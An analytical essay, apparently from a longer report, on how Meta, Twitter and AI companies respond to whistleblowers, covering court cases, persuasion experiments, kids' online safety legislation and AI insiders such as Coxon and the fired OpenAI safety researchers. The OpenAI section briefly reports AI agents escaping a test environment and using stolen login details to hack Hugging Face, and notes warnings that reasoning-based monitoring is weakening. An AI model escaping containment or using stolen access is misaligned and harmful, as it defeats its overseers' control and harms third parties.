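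Before the Oakland trial, Meta asked the judge to stop Béjar from testifying because he had discussed the case in self-deleting messages. Meta argued in a court filing quoted by MLex (2026) that he had acted "in bad faith, or at a minimum with gross negligence". The judge let him testify and called Meta's request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*. But Daily Journal's *Whistleblower can testify at social media addiction trial despite deleted Signal messages* (2026) reports that she warned the deletions could lead to an instruction letting jurors assume the messages were unfavourable.

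Meta had a fair complaint, even if barring him was too severe a remedy. The deleted messages might have shown how closely he was working with the states' lawyers, or nothing of interest, and Meta could not find out which.

The main question to Béjar in Oakland was whether his teams had solved any of the problems he described. He said they had not. The Next Web's *Meta’s first witness told a jury the problem was Mark Zuckerberg’s culture* presented this as an attack more on the idea that solutions existed than on his credibility. Pietsch had made much the same point in 2021, citing the lack of "an exact solution". Béjar answered that useful measures existed but that Meta left them switched off. He likened a safety setting that users must find and enable to an airbag that drivers must activate on every trip.

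Juries found against Meta in New Mexico and Los Angeles. The Tennessee case ended in a settlement, according to CVN's *State of Tennessee v. META Platforms Inc., et al* (2026). The Oakland case also ended in a settlement, and Claims Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $16.7 Billion in Social Media Case* (2026) quotes a clause denying any admission of wrongdoing. The two verdicts suggest that the attacks on Béjar did not defeat the cases he supported, but jurors heard many other witnesses and may have reached the same result without believing him.

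### The cases compared

The table lists these cases alongside the earlier ones. It gives the replies companies made in public or in court, except where noted. A dash means the table includes no official ruling on the main allegations.

| Person and company | Position | Main evidence | Replies | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wylie, Cambridge Analytica (2018) | Part-time contractor, according to the company | Testimony | Expertise challenge; claim that he was starting a rival firm | Regulator confirmed that the firm got Facebook data, but doubted its special powers |
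| Zhang, Facebook (2020) | Data scientist | Documents and testimony | None of the five | Facebook announced the removal of networks she had reported |
| Haugen, Facebook (2021) | Product manager | Documents and testimony | Expertise challenge; selection charge; partisan and backer claims in private, according to the *Journal* | Verdicts support her claims about children; her broadest claim about profit is unproven |
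| Zatko, Twitter (2022) | Head of security | Complaint and testimony | Personnel-record claim; complaint about timing | — |
| Béjar, Meta (2023) | Former engineering director, later consultant | Testimony | Expertise challenge; questions about motives | Two verdicts against Meta and two settlements |
| Wynn-Williams, Meta (2025) | Former policy director | Memoir and testimony | Personnel-record claim; backer claim | — |
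| Baig, WhatsApp (2025) | Security manager of disputed rank | Lawsuit | Personnel-record claim; expertise challenge | Labor Department dismissed his complaint, according to WhatsApp |
| Virtual-reality researchers, Meta (2025) | Researchers | Documents and declarations | Selection charge | — |

In every case the company also disputed the allegations, or at least their importance. Twitter and Meta both used the phrase "false narrative". The companies were much less likely to publish material that outsiders could use to check their claims. Facebook's annotated slides on Instagram are the best exception, and the figure of nearly 180 studies is a weaker one.

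The partisan claim appears only once. Haugen's donations made the claim easy to use against her, but Meta's later critics also had prominent Republican supporters. Blackburn and Grassley helped the virtual-reality researchers, and Tennessee, which called Béjar as its first witness, has a Republican attorney general. It would have been hard to convince conservatives that these critics were working for Democrats.

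The differences may arise because companies use whichever reply is available, calling junior employees uninformed and senior ones disgruntled or paid. This explanation fits the treatment of Zatko and Wynn-Williams well, but Béjar's only partly, because Meta questioned both his motives and his knowledge. Haugen was the least senior of the product staff in the table, yet Facebook's representatives reportedly called her a proxy for a billionaire. Zhang was also junior, but nobody at Facebook publicly called her uninformed.

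The charge of ignorance has also been made against one of Facebook's most senior executives, who was not a whistleblower. In September 2026, a Meta vice president told a New Mexico jury that Sheryl Sandberg's criticism of the company's data handling, made when she was chief operating officer, came from a lack of understanding, according to Law360's *Insider Critiques Of Meta Came From Ignorance, Jury Told*.

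Gaps in what people knew explain the expertise challenges better than rank does. Wylie had left before the 2016 election, Haugen had not worked on teenagers' mental health, and Béjar was a part-time consultant in his second period at Meta. Zhang and the virtual-reality researchers had done the work they were describing, and their companies chose other replies. The same approach can be applied to the other replies by asking when each would have been easy to make:

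| Reply | Easy to make when | Cases that fit | Companies used it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise challenge | The person had a clear gap in direct knowledge | Wylie, Haugen, Béjar | Wylie, Haugen, Béjar, Baig |
| Personnel-record claim | The company had dismissed the person and cited performance | Zhang, Zatko, Wynn-Williams, Baig | Zatko, Wynn-Williams, Baig |
| Selection charge | The person had chosen which internal documents to disclose | Zhang, Haugen, virtual-reality researchers | Haugen, virtual-reality researchers |
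| Backer claim | The person had help from a known critic of the company, or that critic's publicist or lawyers | Haugen, Wynn-Williams, virtual-reality researchers | Haugen, Wynn-Williams |

On this count, companies used 10 of the 13 replies that were easy to make, and only 1 of the 19 that were not. This strong pattern is partly circular, because a company's reply draws attention to the weakness it exploits. Different judgements would also change the numbers. For example, someone could count Twitter's statement that Zatko's account "lacks important context" as a selection charge. A fairer test would have one person list each whistleblower's weak points without seeing the company's reply, and another person classify the replies.

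Facebook, later Meta, left three easy replies unused, so availability does not fully explain which replies companies chose. Facebook did not publicly cite Zhang's poor ratings or accuse her of picking documents. Meta could have pointed out that the virtual-reality researchers had the same lawyers as Haugen, at a charity that had received Omidyar's money, but its press statements about them focused on the documents.

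Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of a person's rank from that of the evidence or the publicity. Six of the eight concern Facebook or Meta, and Stone spoke for the company in three of those, so the table may describe the habits of one communications department better than those of the technology industry. The table also misses most of what companies say in private. It includes the partisan claim against Haugen only because people who knew about the telephone calls talked to the *Journal*.

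## Whether attacks on motive change opinion and policy

According to the *Journal*'s sources, Facebook's staff tried to split the lawmakers who wanted new rules by telling conservatives that Haugen was helping Democrats. In November 2021, Grow Progress, a firm that tests political messages, tried much the same claim on members of the public. It seems to have worked on Donald Trump voters, though the test was small. Senate Republicans and Democrats kept working together on a bill, but it had not become law by August 2026.

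### An experiment on the partisan claim

Berezin's *Regulating Facebook* describes a survey and a subsequent experiment that Grow Progress ran with a political group, the Strategic Victory Fund. On 16 November the firm asked 782 people for their views of Facebook. About 44 per cent wanted more government regulation of the company and 41 per cent opposed it. Supporters of the two parties gave much the same answers, which had not happened on any other issue the firm tested that autumn. Some people blamed Facebook for leaking personal data, some for harming mental health, and others for censoring either conservatives or liberals.

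Over the next two days, the firm randomly assigned 1,199 American adults to six groups. One group read only a placebo message. The other five read an attack on Haugen by Ben Shapiro, the conservative commentator and co-founder of The Daily Wire. One of those five then read a placebo, and the other four each read a different message in favour of regulation. Everyone then answered the survey's question about regulating Facebook.

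Support for regulation was 10 points lower among people who read the attack and a placebo than among those who read only a placebo. The gap was 20 points among Trump voters, but there was no real difference among Biden voters.

These figures are imprecise. If the groups were equal, each had about 200 people. With support near 45 per cent, the standard error of the difference between two groups that size is about 5 points, which gives a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. The true drop could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. If the attack does cut support by 10 points, an experiment of this size would detect the drop only about half the time. The firm would have needed about 390 people in each group to detect it four times out of five.

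The margins of error for Trump and Biden voters are wider still. If each group in the experiment contained 70 Trump voters and 70 Biden voters, the margin would be about 16 points for either set of voters. A 20-point fall among Trump voters is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but a 10-point fall among Biden voters could easily have gone undetected. The difference between the two results would have a margin of about 23 points, which is larger than the difference itself, so the experiment is weak evidence that the attack worked only on Trump voters.

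It also measured support for regulation, not belief in Haugen. Someone could accept everything she said about Instagram and still decide, on hearing about her donations, that a law she favoured would help Democrats. This is harder to sort out because the message contained several charges. It called her "a partisan activist" and mentioned her donations, her complaints about bias at earlier employers, her Democratic advisers and the lawyers she shared with the Ukraine whistleblower. It then urged Congress to reject her call for "burdensome government regulations".

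The line about Congress might have changed Trump voters' views on its own. People often take their view of an unfamiliar policy from politicians and commentators they already trust, and the parties had not yet divided over Facebook. The firm could have worked out how much of the drop came from the attack on Haugen if another group had read only the line about Congress.

Supporters of regulation could apparently win people back without defending Haugen. None of the four messages in favour of regulation mentioned her. One accused Facebook of breaking the law, and another came from a worried parent. A third quoted Roger Wicker, a Republican senator who usually opposed regulation, and the last quoted politicians from both parties. People who read the attack followed by either the law-breaking message or the bipartisan one ended up slightly more supportive of regulation than the placebo group.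 Among Trump voters, the law-breaking message and the Wicker message each eliminated the drop in support.

Berezin concludes that the attack's effect "wasn't durable", but participants answered immediately after reading, so it is unknown how long the effect would have lasted on its own. Every group that read a message in favour of regulation had also read the attack first. Those messages may have reversed the attack's effect, or they may have added support that they would have added anyway.

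The people who ran the experiment were not neutral. Berezin calls the claims about Haugen "conspiracy theories", and one of the project's stated goals was to find messages that would counter them. Random assignment limits how far this could bias the result, because the firm could not choose who read the attack. But the firm did write the replies and decide which comparisons to publish. An independent team could repeat the experiment with a few thousand people and also ask whether they believe the research on teenagers.

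### Experiments on scientists and whistleblowers

Psychologists have compared personal attacks with criticism of evidence more carefully. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 American college students a list of scientific claims, then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from an online panel. The claims were invented or obscure, so that few people would already have an opinion. In one, a Dr Martinez said a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

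Each person read 24 claims, half of them decoys to disguise the purpose of the study. Of the other 12, six appeared alone and six each came with a different kind of criticism. People rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", and the researchers compared the ratings with the average for the same claim when it appeared alone.

| What people read | Average fall, students | Average fall, adults |
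|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in earlier research | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

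The first four kinds of criticism reduced confidence in the claim by about the same amount, and the differences between them were small enough to be chance. The last two had no reliable effect. People who learned that Dr Martinez was a paid consultant to the powder's maker lost about as much confidence in the claim as people who learned that the study had no control group. The researchers had expected attacks on the scientist alone to have less effect than criticism of the study.

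If these results apply to whistleblowers, Facebook's private claim that Haugen was a proxy for Omidyar could have hurt her more than its public remarks about her inexperience. There are good reasons to doubt that they apply fully. Stone pointed to a specific gap in Haugen's knowledge, whereas a reputation for sloppiness is vague gossip. More importantly, people in the experiment had only a scientist's word to judge by. Haugen had documents that Facebook admitted were its own, which should weaken an attack on her motives, even though it is reasonable to discount a motivated source somewhat.

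The experiment also suggests that the effects of attacks do not simply add up. Telling people that a scientist had faked the data counts against both the scientist and the study, yet it did no more damage than pointing out a flaw in the study. Barnes and colleagues think that a second criticism does little further harm once the first has destroyed trust. If they are right, Facebook may have gained little by questioning Haugen's politics to people who already accepted its objections to the size of the Instagram surveys. Grow Progress could have tested this by showing one of its groups those objections instead of Shapiro's message.

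Whistleblowers can arouse suspicion by their choice of audience, even when no company attacks them. In experiments about a fictional hospital doctor who learns that a colleague is overcharging insurers, readers thought much less of the doctor's character if he told a newspaper than if he told the authorities. They thought only slightly better of him for telling a newspaper than for keeping quiet. They were also more likely to suspect him of wanting to do harm if he went to the press. The experimenters varied whom the doctor told but not his motive, so they could not be sure whether suspicion caused the low opinion or followed from it.

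Haugen went to both the authorities and the press, so someone who first heard of her through the SEC complaints may have started with a better opinion of her than someone who first saw her on *60 Minutes*. When Facebook objected to an "orchestrated" media campaign, it drew attention to her dealings with the press, which people were more inclined to distrust.

### What happened in Congress

Senators of both parties treated Haugen as a credible witness in October 2021. This is weak evidence that the partisan claim failed, because Facebook's staff had begun their telephone calls only the day before the hearing. The following years provide better evidence.

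In February 2022 Blackburn, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, traces the bill to the *Journal*'s reporting and a series of five hearings. The Senate version would require platforms to turn on their strongest privacy settings for minors by default and submit to independent audits and research. The audits and research would give outsiders some of the access that Haugen had asked for.

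The bill's main provision is a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to reduce harm from features such as endless scrolling and recommendation algorithms. The bill has not split the Senate along party lines. A version passed there in 2024 by 91 votes to 3, and by August 2026 the bill had 75 cosponsors, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

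The House of Representatives did split. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that House Republicans had tried at least three times in two years to rewrite the bill to win over more of their own members and make courts less likely to strike it down. Democrats opposed each attempt because it removed important provisions. The March version cleared its committee on a party-line vote, the sort of division Facebook's staff had reportedly wanted in 2021.

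The attacks on Haugen seem unlikely to have caused that division. Democrats complained that the bill was too weak, and Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called it a "giant gift" to the technology companies. In June the two sides reached a compromise that left out the duty of care, and the House passed it by 267 votes to 117 as part of a package called the KIDS Act.

The remaining dispute was partly about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell said the House wording would have blocked the recent California lawsuits against social media companies. Pallone, who now supported the package, replied that it was written to let states pass stronger laws. None of the lawmakers Axios quoted mentioned Haugen.

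Blackburn and Blumenthal rejected the House package as "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (*Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026)). On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the senators' version by voice vote. The bill then needed a vote of the full Senate, and the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026)).

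On the same day, the committee split along party lines, 15 to 13, over a bill to make pornography sites check their users' ages. Members of Congress often divide by party over how to protect children online, even without a dispute about a whistleblower.

The claim that Haugen was partisan may have had more influence on which subjects Congress took up. She had talked about hate speech, misinformation and violence abroad as well as teenagers, but the bill that got furthest deals only with minors. In December 2021, lawmakers and aides from both parties had already told the *Journal*, in the article that Fox Business reprinted, that political speech would probably be the sticking point. Hearing that Haugen was a Democrat could have made Republicans warier of her ideas on that subject. But many of them had objected to Facebook's removal of conservative posts before they heard of her, so they would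 probably have been wary anyway.

### Why the bill's progress cannot settle the question

Researchers cannot isolate the attacks' effect on legislation because there is no comparable Congress that saw the same documents but heard nothing about Haugen's politics or backers. Congress also heard a great deal else over five years. In December 2025, for example, Blackburn pressed for the Kids Online Safety Act after new reporting on sex trafficking on Meta's platforms (*Blackburn Calls on Congress to Pass Senate Version of KOSA* (2025)). The bill had 69 cosponsors at the time. The six who joined by the following August may have been responding to that reporting, to the trials of early 2026 or to pressure from parents.

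In June 2026 the Trump administration was offering to support the bill if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). Free speech groups objected to the deal. A senator could have voted for or against the resulting package because of its AI terms, without any view on whether Facebook had harmed teenagers.

Britain and the European Union provide a rough comparison, because few legislators there are likely to have cared whether Haugen gave money to American Democrats. In December 2021 a committee of the British Parliament recommended requiring companies to find and address "reasonably foreseeable harm" from their platforms and to give regulators data such as the share of their users who are children. The committee's chairman credited the *Journal*'s reporting for these changes, according to Fox Business.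 After the disclosures, EU member states settled their disagreements over a draft law on social media, the Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022. Britain passed the Online Safety Act in 2023.

Britain and the European Union, where the partisan claim had least force, passed laws, while the United States, where Facebook's staff reportedly spread it, did not. This does not show that the claim made the difference. Both the British and the European proposals existed before Haugen spoke, and a British government with a majority can usually pass its bills. In the United States, a bill with 91 votes in the Senate can still fail in the House. By one aide's count, senators and aides were also considering at least 30 other proposals on social media in late 2021, which gave lawmakers much to disagree about.

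An attack could also have slowed the bill without leaving any public trace. A doubtful aide might have put off a meeting, or a Republican who liked the bill might have waited for someone else to sponsor it. Neither the comparison with Britain nor a count of votes would show such effects.

### Whether attacks deter other whistleblowers

A company that attacks one whistleblower may frighten others, whatever the public thinks. Popovich (2022), in *Facebook Engaged in Lobbying in Response to Whistleblower Allegations*, took the *Journal*'s December article as evidence that Facebook was trying to deter more people from coming forward. The article supports this only in part. The *Journal* reported that Facebook restricted access to its research to deter leaks, but that it made the partisan claim to divide lawmakers. The restrictions would have kept even employees who were not afraid from copying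 the files, because they could not open them.

The treatment of Haugen did not silence everyone. Béjar, Wynn-Williams and the virtual-reality researchers spoke out against Meta after 2021. Popovich also lists people who made allegations against Apple and Tesla and were in the news in late 2021. But Steven Henkes had reported Tesla to the SEC in 2019, so Facebook's response to Haugen cannot have affected his decision.

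Any list of whistleblowers leaves out the employees who decided to keep quiet. Even if the number of whistleblowers rose, the attacks on Haugen may have deterred some people while her example encouraged others. Some of the virtual-reality researchers at first withheld their names, which suggests that they were afraid, perhaps of hostile publicity, though losing their jobs was a more obvious danger.

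Experiments on rewards give some idea of how deterrence might work. ASIS International (2018), an association of security professionals, describes a study in which Leslie Berger, Stephen Perreault and James Wainberg tested how 166 graduate accounting students responded to financial incentives for reporting fraud. They worried that a large reward can displace moral reasons for reporting. Someone who comes to see whistleblowing as a way to earn money may stay quiet when there is no money to earn.

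Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that rewards benefiting other people instead of the whistleblower made people more willing to report wrongdoing than no reward did, and were no less effective than cash. They also found weak evidence that these rewards worked by making whistleblowing seem more moral.

If potential whistleblowers care about doing something moral, they may also care whether colleagues will see it that way. An employee who watched Facebook's allies call Haugen a party operative could reasonably expect similar treatment. Attacks on motive could plausibly deter people this way, but neither experiment tested it, because the researchers varied the rewards and not the treatment of an earlier whistleblower. Researchers could test it directly by giving employees accounts of how a company responded to a colleague who reported wrongdoing, some with a personal attack and some without, and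 then asking whether they would report a serious problem themselves.

### Whether attacks backfire

Attacking a whistleblower can also keep a story in the news. Facebook's statements about Haugen gave reporters something new to write about after they had covered the documents. Blackburn read Stone's message aloud at the hearing. In late December, almost three months later, the *Journal* published its long article about how the company had fought back, and Popovich summarised it for another audience in January.

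Facebook's leaders decided against suing Haugen because of how it would look, so they seem to have understood the danger. Some of Meta's largest institutional shareholders thought Zuckerberg sounded defensive on a call in late November, according to Fox Business, and were dissatisfied with the company's overall response. They complained that the company had repeated old arguments and announced no big changes, but they may not have minded what it said about Haugen, or even known about the private calls.

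More coverage does not necessarily help the whistleblower. Readers of an article about Facebook's attempt to portray Haugen as a Democrat also learn about her donations and her publicist. Some will think worse of Facebook for bringing them up, and others will think worse of Haugen.

The Grow Progress experiment found little sign of a backlash among Biden voters, the people most likely to have one. Those who read Shapiro's message did not become noticeably more supportive of regulating Facebook, though the margin of error is too wide to rule out a modest rise. They were reading a commentator's opinion, with no hint that Facebook had encouraged anyone to spread it. People who learned from the *Journal* that the company's own staff had been making the calls might have reacted more strongly.

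## How AI company insiders have been received

Since 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have warned that AI companies are taking reckless risks. Some have faced responses like Facebook's to Haugen, though not always from their own employers. OpenAI accused three safety researchers of misconduct after dismissing them in October 2026. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had said he mostly agreed with a researcher who had just resigned in protest. Outsiders, rather than the company, went looking for the researcher's backers.

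### The right-to-warn letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked the companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that about half the signers withheld their names, and that the AI research pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

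The signers themselves made an argument about motive, writing that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Those incentives are a good reason to check what a company says about safety, but they don't prove the company wrong, just as Haugen's donations didn't prove her wrong.

OpenAI answered mildly, saying it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Its answer used none of the five replies. A week earlier it had announced a new Safety and Security Committee, though VentureBeat pointed out that many of the members already sat on OpenAI's board.

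A journalist's article in Platformer, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, made the more awkward objection that the signers called OpenAI reckless without "offering many details". This is almost the opposite of Facebook's charge that Haugen had shown the public an unrepresentative few of its millions of documents, since the signers had shown none. The confidentiality agreements may explain why, but a reader who accepts that explanation still has no documents to check the accusation against.

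Two former OpenAI employees gave more specific accounts later that year. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the letter, told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, faced a "chilling effect". He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. In October, Miles Brundage, who had led a team preparing for AGI, left OpenAI after more than six years and wrote that the company had increasingly restricted the research he could publish. Brundage may have read Kokotajlo's remarks first, but he was describing his own research, so his account helps corroborate them.

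### Jacob Coxon and Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. Coxon argued that it could not withstand competitive pressure, because researchers who see the dangers keep working, believing that a rival will move faster if they stop. By 13 September his posts had 169 million views.

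Anthropic could easily have challenged Jacob Coxon's expertise. He had trained models rather than studied their safety, and reports of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months, according to *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). Pietsch had cited Haugen's short time at Facebook, almost two years, against her.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), instead wrote the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more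 than I disagree with him".

This is the clearest case here of a technology company engaging with what a critic said. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge of irresponsibility, and Amodei later published a plan to keep building. Coxon's complaint was that people who believe in the danger build the technology anyway, so agreeing about the danger does not answer him. Amodei would have to show that Anthropic makes the outcome safer by staying in the race than by leaving it, and Coxon would have to show the reverse.

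Hubinger's support is valuable because he had the direct knowledge that Coxon lacked. He led Anthropic's alignment research, so he would know if the company had a plan for aligning superintelligence. His estimate of the risk is weaker corroboration. People who already worry about AI are more likely to take jobs in alignment, so he and Coxon may agree because they started from similar beliefs rather than because each saw something alarming at work.

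The claim that Coxon had backers came from Pirate Wires, a technology publication, which reported that a public relations firm called DEY. had been booking his interviews, although he had said he was not working with any third-party organisation. The post relies on unnamed sources, one of whom said the firm had also booked Nate Soares, a well-known campaigner on AI risk, for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. The conservative site RedState took up the story under the headline *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*.

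Hiring a publicist is normal for someone whose posts have just reached a hundred million people. Coxon's statement that he was working with nobody is more of a problem. If he was already working with the firm when he said it, he contradicted himself in a way Haugen's critics never caught her doing, and listeners have a reason to be careful about anything that rests on his word alone. But he may have hired the firm later, or meant that nobody had put him up to resigning. The dates of the denial and of his contract with DEY. would settle most of this, though they would not affect Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan.

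Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher who thinks fears of extinction are overblown, wrote that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, though he admitted the exact figure was "online gossip". Goertzel also granted that Coxon "knows what he's doing" technically. The scholarship is weak evidence of a backer's influence, since an award made four years earlier gives a donor little hold over anyone. By Goertzel's own account, Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so unlike Omidyar, he could have lost money if the warning had hurt the company.

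The scholarship is more relevant to what Coxon learned at work, because it suggests that he took the danger seriously before he joined an AI company. If so, he would probably have been alarmed anyway, and listeners can infer little from his alarm about what he saw there. His description of how his colleagues justify carrying on is still evidence, and they can dispute it.

Critics also call Coxon a "doomer" or an effective altruist, which identifies him with a movement but doesn't show whether he is right. They have rarely accused him of acting out of grievance, since he left by choice and no one has pointed to a quarrel with his managers.

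Politicians took the warning seriously. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. One House Democrat told Solender that lawmakers should "act with urgency" (*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). The speaker of the New York City Council invited Coxon to testify on 5 October at a hearing with representatives of some of the largest AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The hearing lets legislators put his claims to people who can dispute them, which senators could not do when Haugen testified alone.

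### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

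OpenAI told CBS News that three safety researchers it fired had broken its policies and "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). On 9 October, the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has alleged a pattern of misconduct but has not published the details.

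This is a personnel-record claim, although OpenAI did not make it in reply to an accusation. The three had not gone public when the company first explained their departure. They answered a week later in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each of them gives a different account of what lay behind the dismissal:

| Researcher | Reason, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | What could test it |
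|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was the way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | His messages to METR, and the rules in force when he sent them |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked | Her requests to IT, and the time at which she reported opening a sensitive email |
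| Balesni | He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests | He removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and kept his managers informed | The material he shared, and what his managers knew |

The two sides disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI says the researchers violated "clear policies". The researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". A dated copy of each policy would show who is right. It would also help to know how OpenAI has treated employees who shared similar information with business partners. If managers enforce the rule only against people who talk to safety auditors, its purpose is not really to protect information.

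Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be true, since the company could have objected to how he handled particular files without objecting to METR's work or to his views on safety. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. OpenAI made its accusation public without the evidence, though it may have legal reasons for withholding the details.

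The accusation has little bearing on most of the letter's recommendations. The researchers warned that it is becoming harder to monitor advanced models by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. To support this, they quoted a senior colleague they call Jakub, presumably OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had publicly described such monitoring as fragile and "trending in a negative direction". Someone who believed everything OpenAI said about the three researchers could still accept the warning on his authority.

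Their motives matter more in judging their claim that the dismissals have frightened colleagues into silence. They were no longer at the company to observe this, and they had an obvious interest in making the dismissals look harmful. Wang wrote on X that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing AI development, which provides a rough baseline for testing the claim. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, that would be some evidence of fear, though employees might also have changed their minds.

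OpenAI had previously dismissed a safety researcher over his handling of information. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who lost his job there in 2024, said one reason the company gave was that he had sent a safety document to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had first checked it for anything sensitive. In *OpenAI #8*, a blog post from that June, thezvi cautions that these details come from Aschenbrenner. His story's close resemblance to Balesni's could mean that OpenAI uses its confidentiality rules against inconvenient people, or that safety researchers tend to share documents more freely than their employer allows.

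According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), at the end of October twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers.

### Forecasts and documents

Haugen's claims that held up best were about what Facebook's researchers had already written. The best-known AI warnings are about things that have not happened, and the insiders who gave them have usually published no internal documents. Listeners therefore have to rely more on the speaker's credibility, as they did with the insider in the worked example who had only an allegation. Questions about expertise and backers are fairer here than they were when Haugen disclosed the Instagram research.

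Waiting to see whether a forecast comes true may not help much either. Suppose Hubinger gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next ten years, and a sceptic gives it 99 per cent. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it survives, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should move only from 50 to about 52 per cent in the sceptic's favour.

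The expertise challenge is also harder to apply to forecasts. Pretraining gave Coxon an unusually close view of how fast models are improving, but no track record of predicting disasters, and nobody else has one for this kind of disaster. Hubinger knows more about alignment and is in the same position. It makes more sense to separate their forecasts from the things they report about the present, which others can check:

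| Claim | Kind of claim | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Haugen: Facebook's research found that some teenagers felt worse because of Instagram | Past finding | Read the research |
| Hubinger: Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | Present state of a company | Ask Anthropic to produce one |
| Korbak and colleagues: advanced models are becoming harder to monitor | Present trend | Run the same tests on older and newer models |
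| Korbak and colleagues: Altman publicly promised independent evaluators access like an employee's | Public commitment | Read his statement of 12 September, then ask the evaluators what access they have |
| Hubinger: AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade | Forecast | No direct check in advance |

Critics call AI insiders vague when they give no details, but insiders who share internal material risk being dismissed for mishandling it. Haugen avoided dismissal by resigning before she gave Facebook's files to the press.

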